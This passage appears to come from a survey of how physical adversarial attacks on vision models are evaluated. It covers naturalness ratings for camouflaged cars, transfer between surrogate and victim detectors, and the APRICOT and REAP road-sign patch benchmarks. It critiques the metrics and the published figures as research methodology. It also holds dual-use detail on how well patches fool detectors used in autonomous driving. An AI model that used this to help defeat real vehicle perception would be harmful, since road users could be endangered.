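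MeshAdv had the highest average naturalness rating of any attack, 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the plain car. AdvCam and DAS scored lower, although their designers had presented them as more natural than other attacks. More effective attacks generally looked less natural, but MeshAdv was an exception. In the team's reproduction, it cut classification accuracy from 77.3% on plain cars to 38.3%, and only DAS cut it further, to 35.9%. Harmless paintwork lowered accuracy to 66.8%.

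*CNCA* (2024), which also had people rate camouflaged cars from 1 to 5, found another exception to the trade-off. Loosening a limit on its pattern lowered the rating from 4.79 to 1.71. The attack was strongest at an intermediate setting, rated 3.54, and loosening the limit further made it both weaker and less natural-looking. The 3.54 can't be compared with MeshAdv's 2.77, because different people rated different images.

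In PAN, changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%, with higher ratings at greater distances and in brighter light. By comparison, MeshAdv's average rating would have to rise by 42% to match the plain car's. The picture used in the pattern had a smaller effect. UPC, AdvCam and DAS all build their patterns around an ordinary image, and switching to a picture of a cat, which rated best, raised their scores by 5% to 8%.

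The ranking of attacks also changed with the test conditions. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at horizontal angles of 135° and 180°, and at a distance of 10 metres. Two teams could therefore reach opposite rankings of the same attacks by choosing different conditions, even if each team tested every attack under the same ones. A combined score that includes a stealth rating, such as hiPAA, has the same problem. Li and colleagues recommend testing under several conditions and propose a standard set of ten views for each attack. Their set keeps the distance at 5 metres, so it would miss the reversal at 10 metres.

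People gave lower ratings when their gaze, recorded by an eye tracker, was more concentrated or rested more on the car. The team suggests that an attack could look more natural by drawing the viewer's gaze elsewhere. But people may have stared at the car because it looked strange. DAS, which was designed to evade human attention, produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

PAN has several weaknesses as a measure of stealth. The raters were 22 years old on average, and they did not agree closely. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete agreement, was 0.22, and it rose to only 0.34 after the team removed the most discordant ratings. Averaging ten or more ratings makes each image's score more stable, but an average is a poor guide to the risk of discovery, because hundreds of people may pass a patch on a busy road and it takes only one suspicious person to report it.

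People also score the same image differently under different instructions, as Wang and colleagues warned in 2004. According to the supplement by Li and colleagues, raters had to judge whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", so a common but ugly car could lose marks. The camera positions are also unlike a pedestrian's view. Three of the four downward angles are 45° or steeper, and the steepest is straight down. In one of the team's tests, the classifier recognised none of the plain cars from that angle.

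### Predicting the ratings with DPA

Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, Li and colleagues also trained a network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict them. DPA needs only the image of the attacked car, not a clean copy for comparison.

An image network first turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. DPA also stores five lists of the same length, $z_1$ to $z_5$, one for each possible rating. It learns these prototypes in training, and each represents the typical features of images with that rating. DPA measures how closely $f(x)$ points in the direction of each prototype, using the cosine of the angle between them, and converts the five results into probabilities:

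$$p_\ell=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),z_\ell)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),z_j)\big)}\qquad\qquad \hat y=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\ell\,p_\ell$$

The predicted score $\hat y$ is the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06 for ratings 1 to 5 give a score of 2.66.

Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors, $\mathcal L_S+8\mathcal L_R+3\mathcal L_A$. The first, $\mathcal L_S$, is the squared difference between the predicted and actual average ratings. The second, $\mathcal L_R$, compares the five probabilities with the actual spread of ratings, because participants said they often hesitated between two numbers. The third, $\mathcal L_A$, compares the parts of the image that most influence the prediction with the parts that people looked at. The team added it after finding that other networks relied on irrelevant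 background details.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings. It is 1 when the images fall in the same order under both ratings and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The rival in each row is the best of the other networks that the team trained on PAN.

| Test images | DPA | Best rival network | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN images held back from training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
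| PAN images of car versions left out of training | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Photographs of a toy car | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

The training data contributed more than DPA's design. MANIQA, an existing quality-assessment network, scored 0.27 on PAN as published and 0.71 after training on PAN's ratings. The second row matters most to a researcher with a new attack, and there DPA is only modestly better than SSIM. The third row uses 504 laboratory photographs of a toy car with printed patterns stuck on it, so a full-size car on a street remains untested. The correlation for LPIPS changes sign between the simulated and photographed cars, so LPIPS ranks one of the two sets in the wrong direction.

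The team also used DPA to design attacks. When it added DPA's predicted rating to the goals that DAS optimises, 11 new raters scored the resulting patterns 18.9% higher. Attackers who optimise for DPA's score can no longer cite it as evidence of stealth, because a pattern may score well by exploiting the network's mistakes. They need new human ratings, like those the team collected.

### General-purpose models as raters

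Multimodal models, which accept both images and text, offer another cheap substitute for human raters. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the images from their human study. It rated 96% of the real images as real and recognised 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the six attacks, but only 61% from the fifth and 29% from the sixth, AdvPP. People also rated AdvPP's images as the most real-looking, so the model did worst on the kind of attack that a stealth test most needs to identify. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using it only for a first screening, which would cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with $293 for a full human study.

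GPT-4o is now an old model. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) had people and GPT-6.1 Sol rate the naturalness of adversarial logos, and both ranked the same method first in visible and infrared images. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a model can stand in for human raters, because agreeing on the best of a few methods is easier than agreeing on individual images. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a judge based on GPT-5 to rate patches from 1 to 5. It treats the scores as a sanity check and leaves larger tests against human raters to future work.

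### Looking unnatural and being noticed

A claim that people cannot tell an attacked object from a clean one needs a stricter test than most papers apply. A study that finds no significant difference between the two sets of ratings may have had too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that its average rating is within a set margin of the average for real images. They set the margin at 0.2 points on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. All six attacks failed. AdvPP came closest, at −0.52 compared with 0.59 for real images, a gap of 1.11 points. In PAN, the gap between MeshAdv and the plain car was 1.16 points on a scale of the same width, although those raters were answering a different question.

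Other studies ask people to find the attack. For *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background tried to pick out the attacked image in each pair. They succeeded in 4.2% of pairs with the new, nearly invisible patches and 94.5% of pairs with an older method. They had the advantage of a clean copy beside the attacked image, which nobody has on the road. They also knew that an attack might be present, and the researchers thought that repeated comparisons had made some of them more suspicious.

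A high naturalness rating can be a sign of failure. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested appearing attacks, objects that a detector should take for a stop sign and a person should not. In a survey of 121 people, 41% said the paper's own design was likely to appear in daily life. A rival design with the word "STOP" on it reached 63%, but 68% of people also took it for a real stop sign, so it deceived people as well as the detector. The daily-life question had no control image, so the yes rate for an ordinary sign is unknown.

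None of these ratings measures how likely someone on a street is to notice an attack, become suspicious and act on it. PAN's raters had 2.5 seconds to look at a car and no other task. A driver watching the traffic may never look at the altered object, and a resident who passes a sign every day may spot a change that a stranger would accept.

*SeamCam* (2026) automatically scores how hard a camouflaged object is to spot, which comes closer to measuring whether people notice it. The score matched people's judgments much better than an earlier measure did, but the test images showed ordinary camouflage rather than attacks. What people do after noticing matters most in a car with driver assistance. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that drivers may see stickers or odd lighting on a sign and take back control, which would limit the harm. Measuring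 how often drivers do this would require drivers who have not been warned, a road or simulator that keeps them busy, and a record of whether they intervene in time.

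## Scoring transfer from one model to another

Transferability matters because an attacker often cannot find out which vision model a car or security camera uses. To measure it, researchers design an attack on one model (the surrogate), test it unchanged on several others (the victims), and report the success rates in a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim.

### The surrogate-victim table

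The entry for surrogate $s$ and victim $v$ is the transfer rate:

$$R_{s,v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f_v(x_n^{(s)})\neq y_n\}$$

Here $x_n^{(s)}$ is the $n$th of $N$ attacked images, $f_v$ gives the victim model's prediction, and $y_n$ is the correct label. Entries with $s=v$ are white-box success rates, so they are not evidence of transfer.

A table with many victims needs a summary, and the choice of summary can decide which attack looks better. Suppose that two attacks, both designed on model A, have these transfer rates on four other models:

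| | B | C | D | E | Average | Worst case | Models fooled at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 95% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 60% | 15% | 2 of 4 |
| Attack 2 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 3 of 4 |

Attack 1 has the higher average, but attack 2 has the better worst case and fools more models. Attack 1 is better for an attacker who is equally likely to meet any of the four models, while attack 2 is better for one who needs a reasonable chance against whichever model they meet. The number of models fooled, in the last column, also depends on the cut-off. At 60% instead of 50%, attack 1 fools two models and attack 2 only one.

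Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 digital attacks on 18 classifiers and found that which attack works better can depend on the type of classifier. The classifiers included convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which cut it into tiles and compare the tiles with one another. Two of the attacks, LinBP and SGM, used the CNN ResNet-50 as their surrogate. On three other CNNs, LinBP succeeded 80% of the time on average and SGM 71%. On seven transformers, SGM did better, with 16% to LinBP's 11%, so a team that tested only CNNs would have chosen the weaker attack for use on transformers.

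Yu and colleagues propose three ways to summarize transfer across several victim models. The first averages the outputs of all the models and tests whether an image fools the combined model. The second counts how many models each image fools. The third, which is the strictest, counts only images that fool every model. The researchers found no image that transferred to all the popular models.

They also use a different denominator, counting only the images that fool the surrogate. Their fooling rate is the share of those images that also fool the victim. If an attack fools the surrogate on 50 of 100 images, and the victim on 40 of those 50 and no others, its fooling rate is 80%, while the formula above gives 40%.

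Some averages even include the surrogate. For each digital attack, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) averages success rates over the surrogate and 12 other models and defences. By that average, VA-I-FGSM beats the fast method, whose images Kurakin's team printed in 2016, by 32.3% to 30.3%. But VA-I-FGSM fooled the surrogate 99.4% of the time, while the fast method fooled it 49.2% of the time. Without the surrogate, the fast method leads by 28.7% to 26.7%.

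### Twenty-three digital attacks on equal terms

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined whether researchers were comparing transfer attacks fairly. They ran 23 attacks against nine defences (methods of making a model harder to fool) on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet. All the attacks were digital, altering pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, so the study is a guide to comparing attacks, but its results don't measure how well a printed patch transfers. A later version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), added a model built to resist transfer and a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision.

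The team sorted the attacks into five categories by the part of the design process that each one changes:

- Gradient stabilisation steadies the direction of successive design steps.
- Input augmentation computes each step on altered copies of the image, for instance resized or shifted ones.
- Feature disruption targets the surrogate's internal activations instead of its final answer.
- Surrogate refinement modifies the surrogate itself.
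- Generative modelling trains a second network to produce the changes.

Researchers had often added a new technique to an older attack and compared the combination with the older attack alone. This can show that the new technique helps, but not that it is better than similar techniques. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested each technique by itself against others in its category.

Zhao and colleagues also gave similar attacks the same settings, which overturned some published rankings. Input-augmentation attacks get stronger as they use more altered copies. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, a 2021 attack called VT scored 68.62% with 20 copies, while DI, from 2019, scored 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20. The number of design steps matters too. Gradient-stabilisation attacks reached full strength within ten steps and could then lose transfer by fitting the surrogate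 too closely, whereas the team gave the other step-by-step attacks 50 steps to reach full strength. Giving every attack the same small number of steps would favour gradient-stabilisation attacks. The team recommends plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps.

No attack was best against every defence. A generative attack called CDA succeeded on 62.0% of images against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean images before they are classified, but on only 3.9% against another image cleaner, NRP. The researchers attribute the difference to what each defence learned to remove. NRP's training included smooth, large-scale changes like CDA's, while DiffPure's used fine random noise.

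The transfer rate also counts mistakes that the victim model would have made without any attack. One defended model in the study misclassified 22.2% of the clean images. PGD, the baseline attack, scored 22.1% against that model, which is no more than the model's ordinary error rate. All but one of the 23 attacks scored 26% or less against it. In their road-sign tests, Eykholt and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting only positions from which the classifier recognised the clean sign.

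Transfer scores that accept any wrong label can also count trivial mistakes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many ImageNet classes are very similar in meaning, which weakens these scores. Making a model output a label the attacker has chosen is much harder. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, two gradient-stabilisation attacks had success rates below 3% on that task, and a third averaged 9.4%.

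The team scored stealth beside transfer because an attack can gain one by losing some of the other, and a reader who saw only the transfer rates could mistake a more visible change for a better design. Attacks under the same limit on the change per pixel differed in visibility, although researchers usually assume that such a limit makes them equally hard to see. PGD scored 0.175 on LPIPS, where higher means more visible, and a generative attack called BIA scored 0.400. BIA also transferred better, fooling DenseNet-121 on 97.1% of images compared with PGD's 79.6%. Almost all 23 attacks were more visible than PGD on five image-quality measures. Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of images and rated the generative attacks, which generally transferred best, as the lowest in visual quality.

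Several teams have since proposed a standard test for digital transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li et al., 2023) compared more than 30 methods on ten models, and *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offered a framework with ten methods. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues still found no standard framework and proposed their own, based on a review of more than 100 methods.

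### How physical studies report transfer

Physical studies have to make the same choices and also decide what to print and where to put the camera. Three recent ones made almost entirely different choices. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested RFCoA, an attack that takes features that several models associate with another class and blends them into a photograph. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) presented TriPatch, a patch that hides people from detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced JMOF, a framework that designs a pattern for a whole car.

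| | RFCoA | TriPatch | JMOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Image classification | Detecting people | Detecting cars |
| Surrogates | Three CNNs together | Eight detectors, one at a time | Four detectors together |
| Victims | Nine other classifiers | The other seven detectors | The other detectors in a pool |
| Digital images | ImageNet photographs | INRIA and MS-COCO photographs | CARLA scenes |
| Main score | Share given the attacker's chosen label | mAP left after the attack | Share with confidence below 50% |
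| Physical test | 10 cm prints, from 10 to 20 cm | 24 cm patch, from 0.5 to 1.5 m | Model car at 1:18 scale |
| Victims in the physical test | Surrogates and unseen models | Not named | Surrogates and unseen models |

Wang, Chou and colleagues ran the same 12 classifiers on digital files and on photographs of prints. RFCoA's success on VGG-19, a close relative of one of its surrogates, fell from 96% on files to 67% on prints. On Wide ResNet-101, a less closely related network, it fell from 43% to 39%. Averaged over the nine unseen models, success on prints was 44% at 10 centimetres, 41% at 15 and 38% at 20, distances far shorter than those at which a car has to read a sign. With the camera at 45°, it was 22%.

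The study counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. This was sensible because printing and photographing alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 76% to 60%, and errors caused by a poor photograph are unlikely to match one particular label out of a thousand.

TriPatch's main score is mAP, with each detector's output on the clean images as the correct answer. Every detector therefore starts at 100%, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. People whom the detector missed before the attack do not enter the score at all. The paper gives the number of detectors as seven but lists eight. These are some of its results on INRIA, a set of photographs of pedestrians:

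| | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv2** | 0.89% | 4.99% | 15.67% | 44.25% |
| **YOLOv5** | 0.29% | 6.19% | 23.47% | 32.21% |
| **YOLOv9** | 0.31% | 7.76% | 6.95% | 32.75% |
| **Faster R-CNN** | 1.15% | 10.21% | 14.83% | 28.40% |

The paper's table labels put the victim detectors in the rows, but its text puts them in the columns. A patch designed on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 1.15% on one reading and 44.25% on the other. The text is probably right. If the labels were correct, the YOLOv2 patch would work better against every other detector than the patch designed on that detector, which is hard to believe.

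Averages over all pairs of different detectors avoid the problem, because they are the same on either reading. The average remaining mAP is 16.4% on INRIA and 10.5% on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. When surrogate and victim are the same, the averages are 10.4% and 3.8%, so the patches lose only some of their strength on other detectors. Both averages are lower on MS-COCO, which suggests the attacks are more effective there, although the paper describes them as generally more effective on INRIA.

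The study also compares TriPatch with five rival attacks, but it uses TriPatch's same-model results, so the comparison does not show whether TriPatch transfers better than its rivals.

Liu and colleagues report success rates for JMOF in CARLA and on a model car:

| | Surrogates | Other CNNs | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Model car | 65.71% | 72.76% | 70.63% |

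The study's definition of success does not exclude views in which the detector was already less than 50% confident about the unpainted car, so some successes may not be due to the pattern. However, the study controls unusually well for the quality of the rendering software, which affects how strong an attack is. The team redesigned several older attacks with its own renderer before comparing them with JMOF. The older attacks improved but remained weaker than JMOF.

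The study also tested transfer between tasks, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) distinguishes from transfer between models and between training datasets. Liu and colleagues took a pattern designed on two detectors and tested it on segmentation models, which label every pixel. The overlap between the predicted and true car areas fell from 85% to 55% for MaskFormer, but only from 84% to 80% for SAN. A single figure for transfer between tasks would not show that difference.

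### The victims can matter more than the attack

If the columns of TriPatch's table are the victims, the choice of victim affects the score far more than the choice of surrogate. Averaged over the other seven detectors, the remaining mAP on INRIA ranges from 13% to 19% depending on the surrogate. Averaged over surrogates, it ranges from 0.4% for YOLOv2 to 36% for Faster R-CNN. A team could improve its average a great deal without changing the patch by testing it on more victims like YOLOv2.

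Transferred attacks work better on some victims than on others, partly because some victims are easier to fool and some are more like the surrogate. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that transfer depends heavily on this similarity, so a model can resist a transferred attack merely because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. Zhang and colleagues collect explanations for transfer, including that models learn similar features and that the sets of changes that fool them overlap.

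Liu and colleagues measured similarity directly. For detectors $a$ and $b$, let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input would most affect each one's result. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}$$

A value near 1 means that a change affects both detectors in much the same way. The team started with the two least similar detectors in its pool, then repeatedly added the one least like those already chosen. Two closely related surrogates, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, produced a pattern that transferred far worse than patterns from more varied pairs. A fifth surrogate added little because the chosen four already covered its gradients well.

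A model's type can be a poor guide to how similar it is to other models. A pattern designed on Swin-T, a transformer, transferred better to CNNs than one designed on YOLOv3, a CNN, because Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the other CNNs in the pool than YOLOv3's were. Labelling victim models "CNNs" and "transformers" therefore does not show how much they differ from the model the attack was designed on.

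JMOF's selection method may also explain why its pattern fooled the unseen detectors more often than it fooled the surrogates. Choosing the most distinctive models as surrogates tends to leave the more typical ones as victims. The selection used gradients from every model in the pool, including those later used as victims. An attacker facing an unknown model would not have those gradients, so JMOF's transfer rates may be higher than that attacker would achieve.

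### Testing new models and new conditions together

It would be convenient to measure transfer on image files and physical robustness on the surrogate, then combine the two results. This would work if a change of conditions reduced success by the same proportion on every model. The five attacks that Wang, Chou and colleagues printed allow a check. The table gives success rates as the camera moved from 10 to 20 centimetres away:

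| Attack | Surrogates | Proportion lost | Unseen models | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/Paste | 41% to 30% | 27% | 14% to 9% | 36% |
| TPA | 45% to 36% | 20% | 10% to 7% | 30% |
| RFLA | 45% to 34% | 24% | 16% to 10% | 38% |
| CleanSheet | 46% to 37% | 20% | 19% to 12% | 37% |
| RFCoA | 83% to 74% | 11% | 44% to 38% | 14% |

All five attacks lost a larger proportion of their success on the unseen models, though each figure is uncertain because the team printed only 100 images per attack and the success rates on unseen models are low. JMOF showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, losing 14% of its success on the surrogates and 11% to 12% on the other detectors when it moved from the simulator to the model car. Neither pattern can serve as a general correction, so researchers have to test the physical attack on unseen models.

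Digital results can also rank attacks in the wrong order. On VGG-19, CleanSheet succeeded on 89% of files, second only to RFCoA, and TPA on 65%. On prints, CleanSheet fell to 35% and TPA to 39%. CleanSheet's 24-point lead had disappeared, though a four-point gap is too small to show that TPA is better on prints.

Testing transfer and physical robustness together need not take much more work than testing robustness alone. Printing an attack and photographing it from many positions takes labour, but researchers can then run the same photographs through any number of models. The TriPatch team photographed its patch at three distances and three angles, in 180 trials. Running those images through all eight detectors would have produced a separate transfer table for every distance and angle. These tables would show which detectors the patch still fooled from the side, although the eight sets of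 results would not be independent, because they would share the same light and camera. Simulated images also take little labour to produce, and one simulator benchmark covers 48 detectors. Commercial cars are harder to include, because researchers may be able to observe only how the car responds.

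## REAP and patches rendered onto real photographs

Photographs of a printed patch can be used to test new detectors, but not new patches. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) has this limit because it is a fixed set of about 1,000 such photographs. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by using software to add patches to ordinary street photographs.

### APRICOT, a fixed set of printed patches

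APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. Each patch is an appearing attack, designed to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple, a clock or a person. Twenty volunteers took the patches, each 10 inches (25 cm) across, to public places in the summer of 2019 and photographed them with their phones, varying the distance, angle and setting as they liked. A patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

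The team had no photographs of the same scenes without the patch, so it could not compare a detector's output with and without it. It counted a success when a detector reported an object with a confidence above 0.3 in a box that overlapped the patch and was at most twice its size. The size limit excludes real objects behind the patch, such as a bench it rests on.

The table gives the success rates of patches against the detectors they were designed for:

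| Detector | Chosen label, digital patch | Chosen label, photographed patch | Any label, digital patch | Any label, photographed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patch size explains much of the fall in the rate for the chosen label, because the digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN gave the chosen label for 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the photographed ones. The rate for any label still fell by about half or more at that size. The adversarial pattern may not have caused some of those detections, since square patches often produced the label "kite" and round ones "doughnut". The team did not test plain coloured shapes for comparison.

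Braunegg and colleagues concluded that digital tests give an attacker some confidence about how a patch will work in the real world. Researchers have also used the photographs to test defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021), for example, added exact outlines of the patches for work on finding and removing them. But anyone testing a new patch has to print it and take new photographs.

### How REAP adds a patch to a real sign

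Hingun and colleagues saw problems with every existing way to test a patch on a road sign. Tests with printed patches cover too few images to support statistical conclusions, and teams test under different conditions. Simulated worlds take a lot of work to build and look less real than photographs. Many digital tests paste the patch somewhere on an image, ignoring the angle of the sign and the light on it. REAP keeps the street, the sign and the camera view from a real photograph and simulates only the patch.

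The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of 20,000 street images from around the world. The team annotated 14,651 signs in 8,433 of these images. The benchmark has two versions. REAP uses the 100 most common types of sign, and the simpler REAP-S uses 11 groups based on shape and size.

To place a patch, the software traces the outline of the sign and fits an ellipse or a polygon to it. It then picks four reference points, such as four corners of a stop sign, and computes the perspective transform that maps a front-facing sign onto those points. The same transform tilts and shrinks the patch to match. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform. The researchers checked every annotation by eye and corrected the errors.

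REAP specifies patch sizes in inches, which requires knowing the size of the real sign. A photograph doesn't show that, so REAP assigns each group of signs a standard American size. REAP-S treats stop signs as 36 inches wide, for example, although real ones can be 24, 36 or 48 inches.

The software also adjusts the patch to the light. Let $P$ be the patch, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The adjusted patch is

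$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.7, then $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. White parts of the patch become light grey (0.7), black parts become dark grey (0.2), and the contrast halves.

The finished image is

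$$X'=t_g(M)\odot t_g(\alpha P+\beta)+\big(1-t_g(M)\big)\odot X$$

where $X$ is the original photograph, $t_g$ is the perspective transform, $M$ is a mask that marks the patch's place on the sign, and $\odot$ multiplies images pixel by pixel. Every step is differentiable, so researchers can also use the rendering to design patches. Testing one detector on the whole benchmark takes about five hours on a single graphics processor.

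To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch. It then rendered the same patch onto the clean photograph in each of the 44 pairs and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners more accurately than simpler transforms, with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. The lighting formula had an average pixel error of 0.110, about 28 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Two more complicated methods did about equally well, at 0.113 and 0.117.

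This check measured whether rendered patches look like printed ones, but not whether they have the same effect on a detector. A pixel error of 0.110 could leave an attack intact or ruin it. REAP also used the 44 pairs to choose the 20th percentile over other settings, so they are not an independent test of that choice.

### Results by detector and patch size

Like the formula Eykholt and colleagues used for road signs, REAP's ASR counts only signs the model got right before the attack. But in REAP, an attack succeeds if the detector either misses the patched sign or gives it any wrong class.

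REAP's ASR leaves out signs that the detector misses even without a patch, which lowers the result considerably. On REAP-S, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of the signs without a patch and 50.5% with a small patch. Counting every missed sign as a success would give an ASR of 50.5%, whereas REAP's ASR is 39.2%.

Hingun and colleagues designed one white-box patch for each group of signs and tested three sizes. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, the medium one 10 by 20, and the large one consists of two medium patches. For comparison, they ran a type of synthetic test common in earlier work. They pasted a clean drawing of each sign at random onto a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15°. They set the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests.

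The final column shows detectors after adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from patched images with the correct labels.

| Detector | Patch | ASR, synthetic signs | ASR, REAP-S | ASR, REAP-S, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| | Medium | 88.3% | 56.1% | 23.5% |
| | Large | 99.6% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | Small | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
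| | Medium | 91.1% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| | Large | 100.0% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| DINO | Small | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| | Medium | 72.6% | 38.4% | 0.1% |
| | Large | 96.4% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

The small patch was roughly half as effective on real signs as on drawn ones. The large patch still succeeded on more than 80% of real signs against every undefended detector. Earlier experiments on stop signs used patches of about that size, so REAP does not contradict their high success rates.

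For the version with 100 sign types, the paper reports miss rates instead of success rates. The small patch raised the share of missed signs from 4.3% to 15.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 33.7% for YOLOF, and from 14.1% to 32.0% for DINO.

Two summary figures in the paper's text understate how effective the attacks are. The text gives the rise in missed signs on REAP-S as 8 to 12 percentage points for the small patch, but the table shows 23 to 32. The conclusion gives a success rate of less than 28% on an undefended model, but the table's figures for all three are higher. These numbers may be left over from an earlier version, since the team revised the benchmark in 2023.

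The averages also hide large differences between signs. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 80% of square signs but only 28% of octagonal stop signs. This may be partly because the patch covers about 18% of the square sign and 9% of the stop sign. Against DINO, it succeeded on only 2% of stop signs. The averages give each of the 11 groups equal weight, although circular signs make up more than half of the benchmark. Weighting the groups by their number of signs would lower the small patch's ASR to about 32% for Faster R-CNN, 30% for YOLOF and 26% for DINO.

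### Why synthetic signs give different answers

Hingun and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the 11 groups' scores on the two tests and concluded that synthetic results do not predict realistic ones. That conclusion is broader than their figures support. For the small patch, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF, so the synthetic test puts the groups in roughly the same order as the realistic test.

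The synthetic test mainly gets the size of the scores wrong. Against YOLOF, seven of the 11 groups scored 100% on synthetic signs, so the test cannot separate them. The same seven ranged from 25% to 89% on REAP-S. The synthetic test also made YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN (88.6% against 73.1%), while on REAP-S the two were almost equal. Synthetic scores also depend heavily on the test's settings. Changing the range of rotation alone moved the ASR by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

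Lighting accounts for a large part of the gap between the synthetic and realistic tests, because a patch at full digital contrast is a stronger attack than the same patch in the duller range of a photographed sign. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the small patch's ASR by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 points for YOLOF, a little under half of the gap in each case. Geometry mattered much less. Under attack, YOLOF had an mAP of 47.4% with the full rendering, 46.0% with shifting and scaling in place of the perspective transform, and 30.6% without the lighting adjustment.

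Even in a realistic benchmark, how dangerous a patch appears depends on the settings. YOLOF's mAP under attack was 41.7% when the lighting formula used the 5th percentile instead of the 20th, and 50.4% when it used the 30th. The choice of percentile was based on 44 pairs of photographs.

Researchers who use simulators face the same choice. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that CARLA's realistic daylight bleached the patches' colours and made the patches hard to optimise, so the team removed those lighting effects. REAP's results suggest that removing them would make patches look stronger than they would be on a sunny street.

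### Detectors trained to resist patches

Adversarial training cut the small patch's ASR on REAP-S to 12.7% or less for all three detectors. Against the large patch, it protected only DINO well. On the version with 100 types of sign, the detectors' mAP on unpatched images stayed about the same or rose after adversarial training.

The defended DINO's results in that version look too good, because it missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to the patches it saw in training. When they then covered whole signs with a patch, every other detector failed on more than 99% of the signs, but the defended DINO still classified about a third correctly, perhaps from their outlines. Many of its errors were mild, because it confused signs of the same shape but different sizes.

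Hingun and colleagues also designed a separate patch for each photograph, which should be the strongest possible attack. This raised the small patch's ASR against the defended models to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO. They called their conclusion tentative, and repeated on a 2023 conference poster that adversarial training seemed very effective but also seemed to overfit to the attack.

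*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) gives more reason for caution. It tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, with 94,000 images, and found that attacks adapted to a defence could often get past it. REAP's attackers had full access to the defended models, but they used only two attack algorithms.

### Whether patches are a smaller threat than researchers believed

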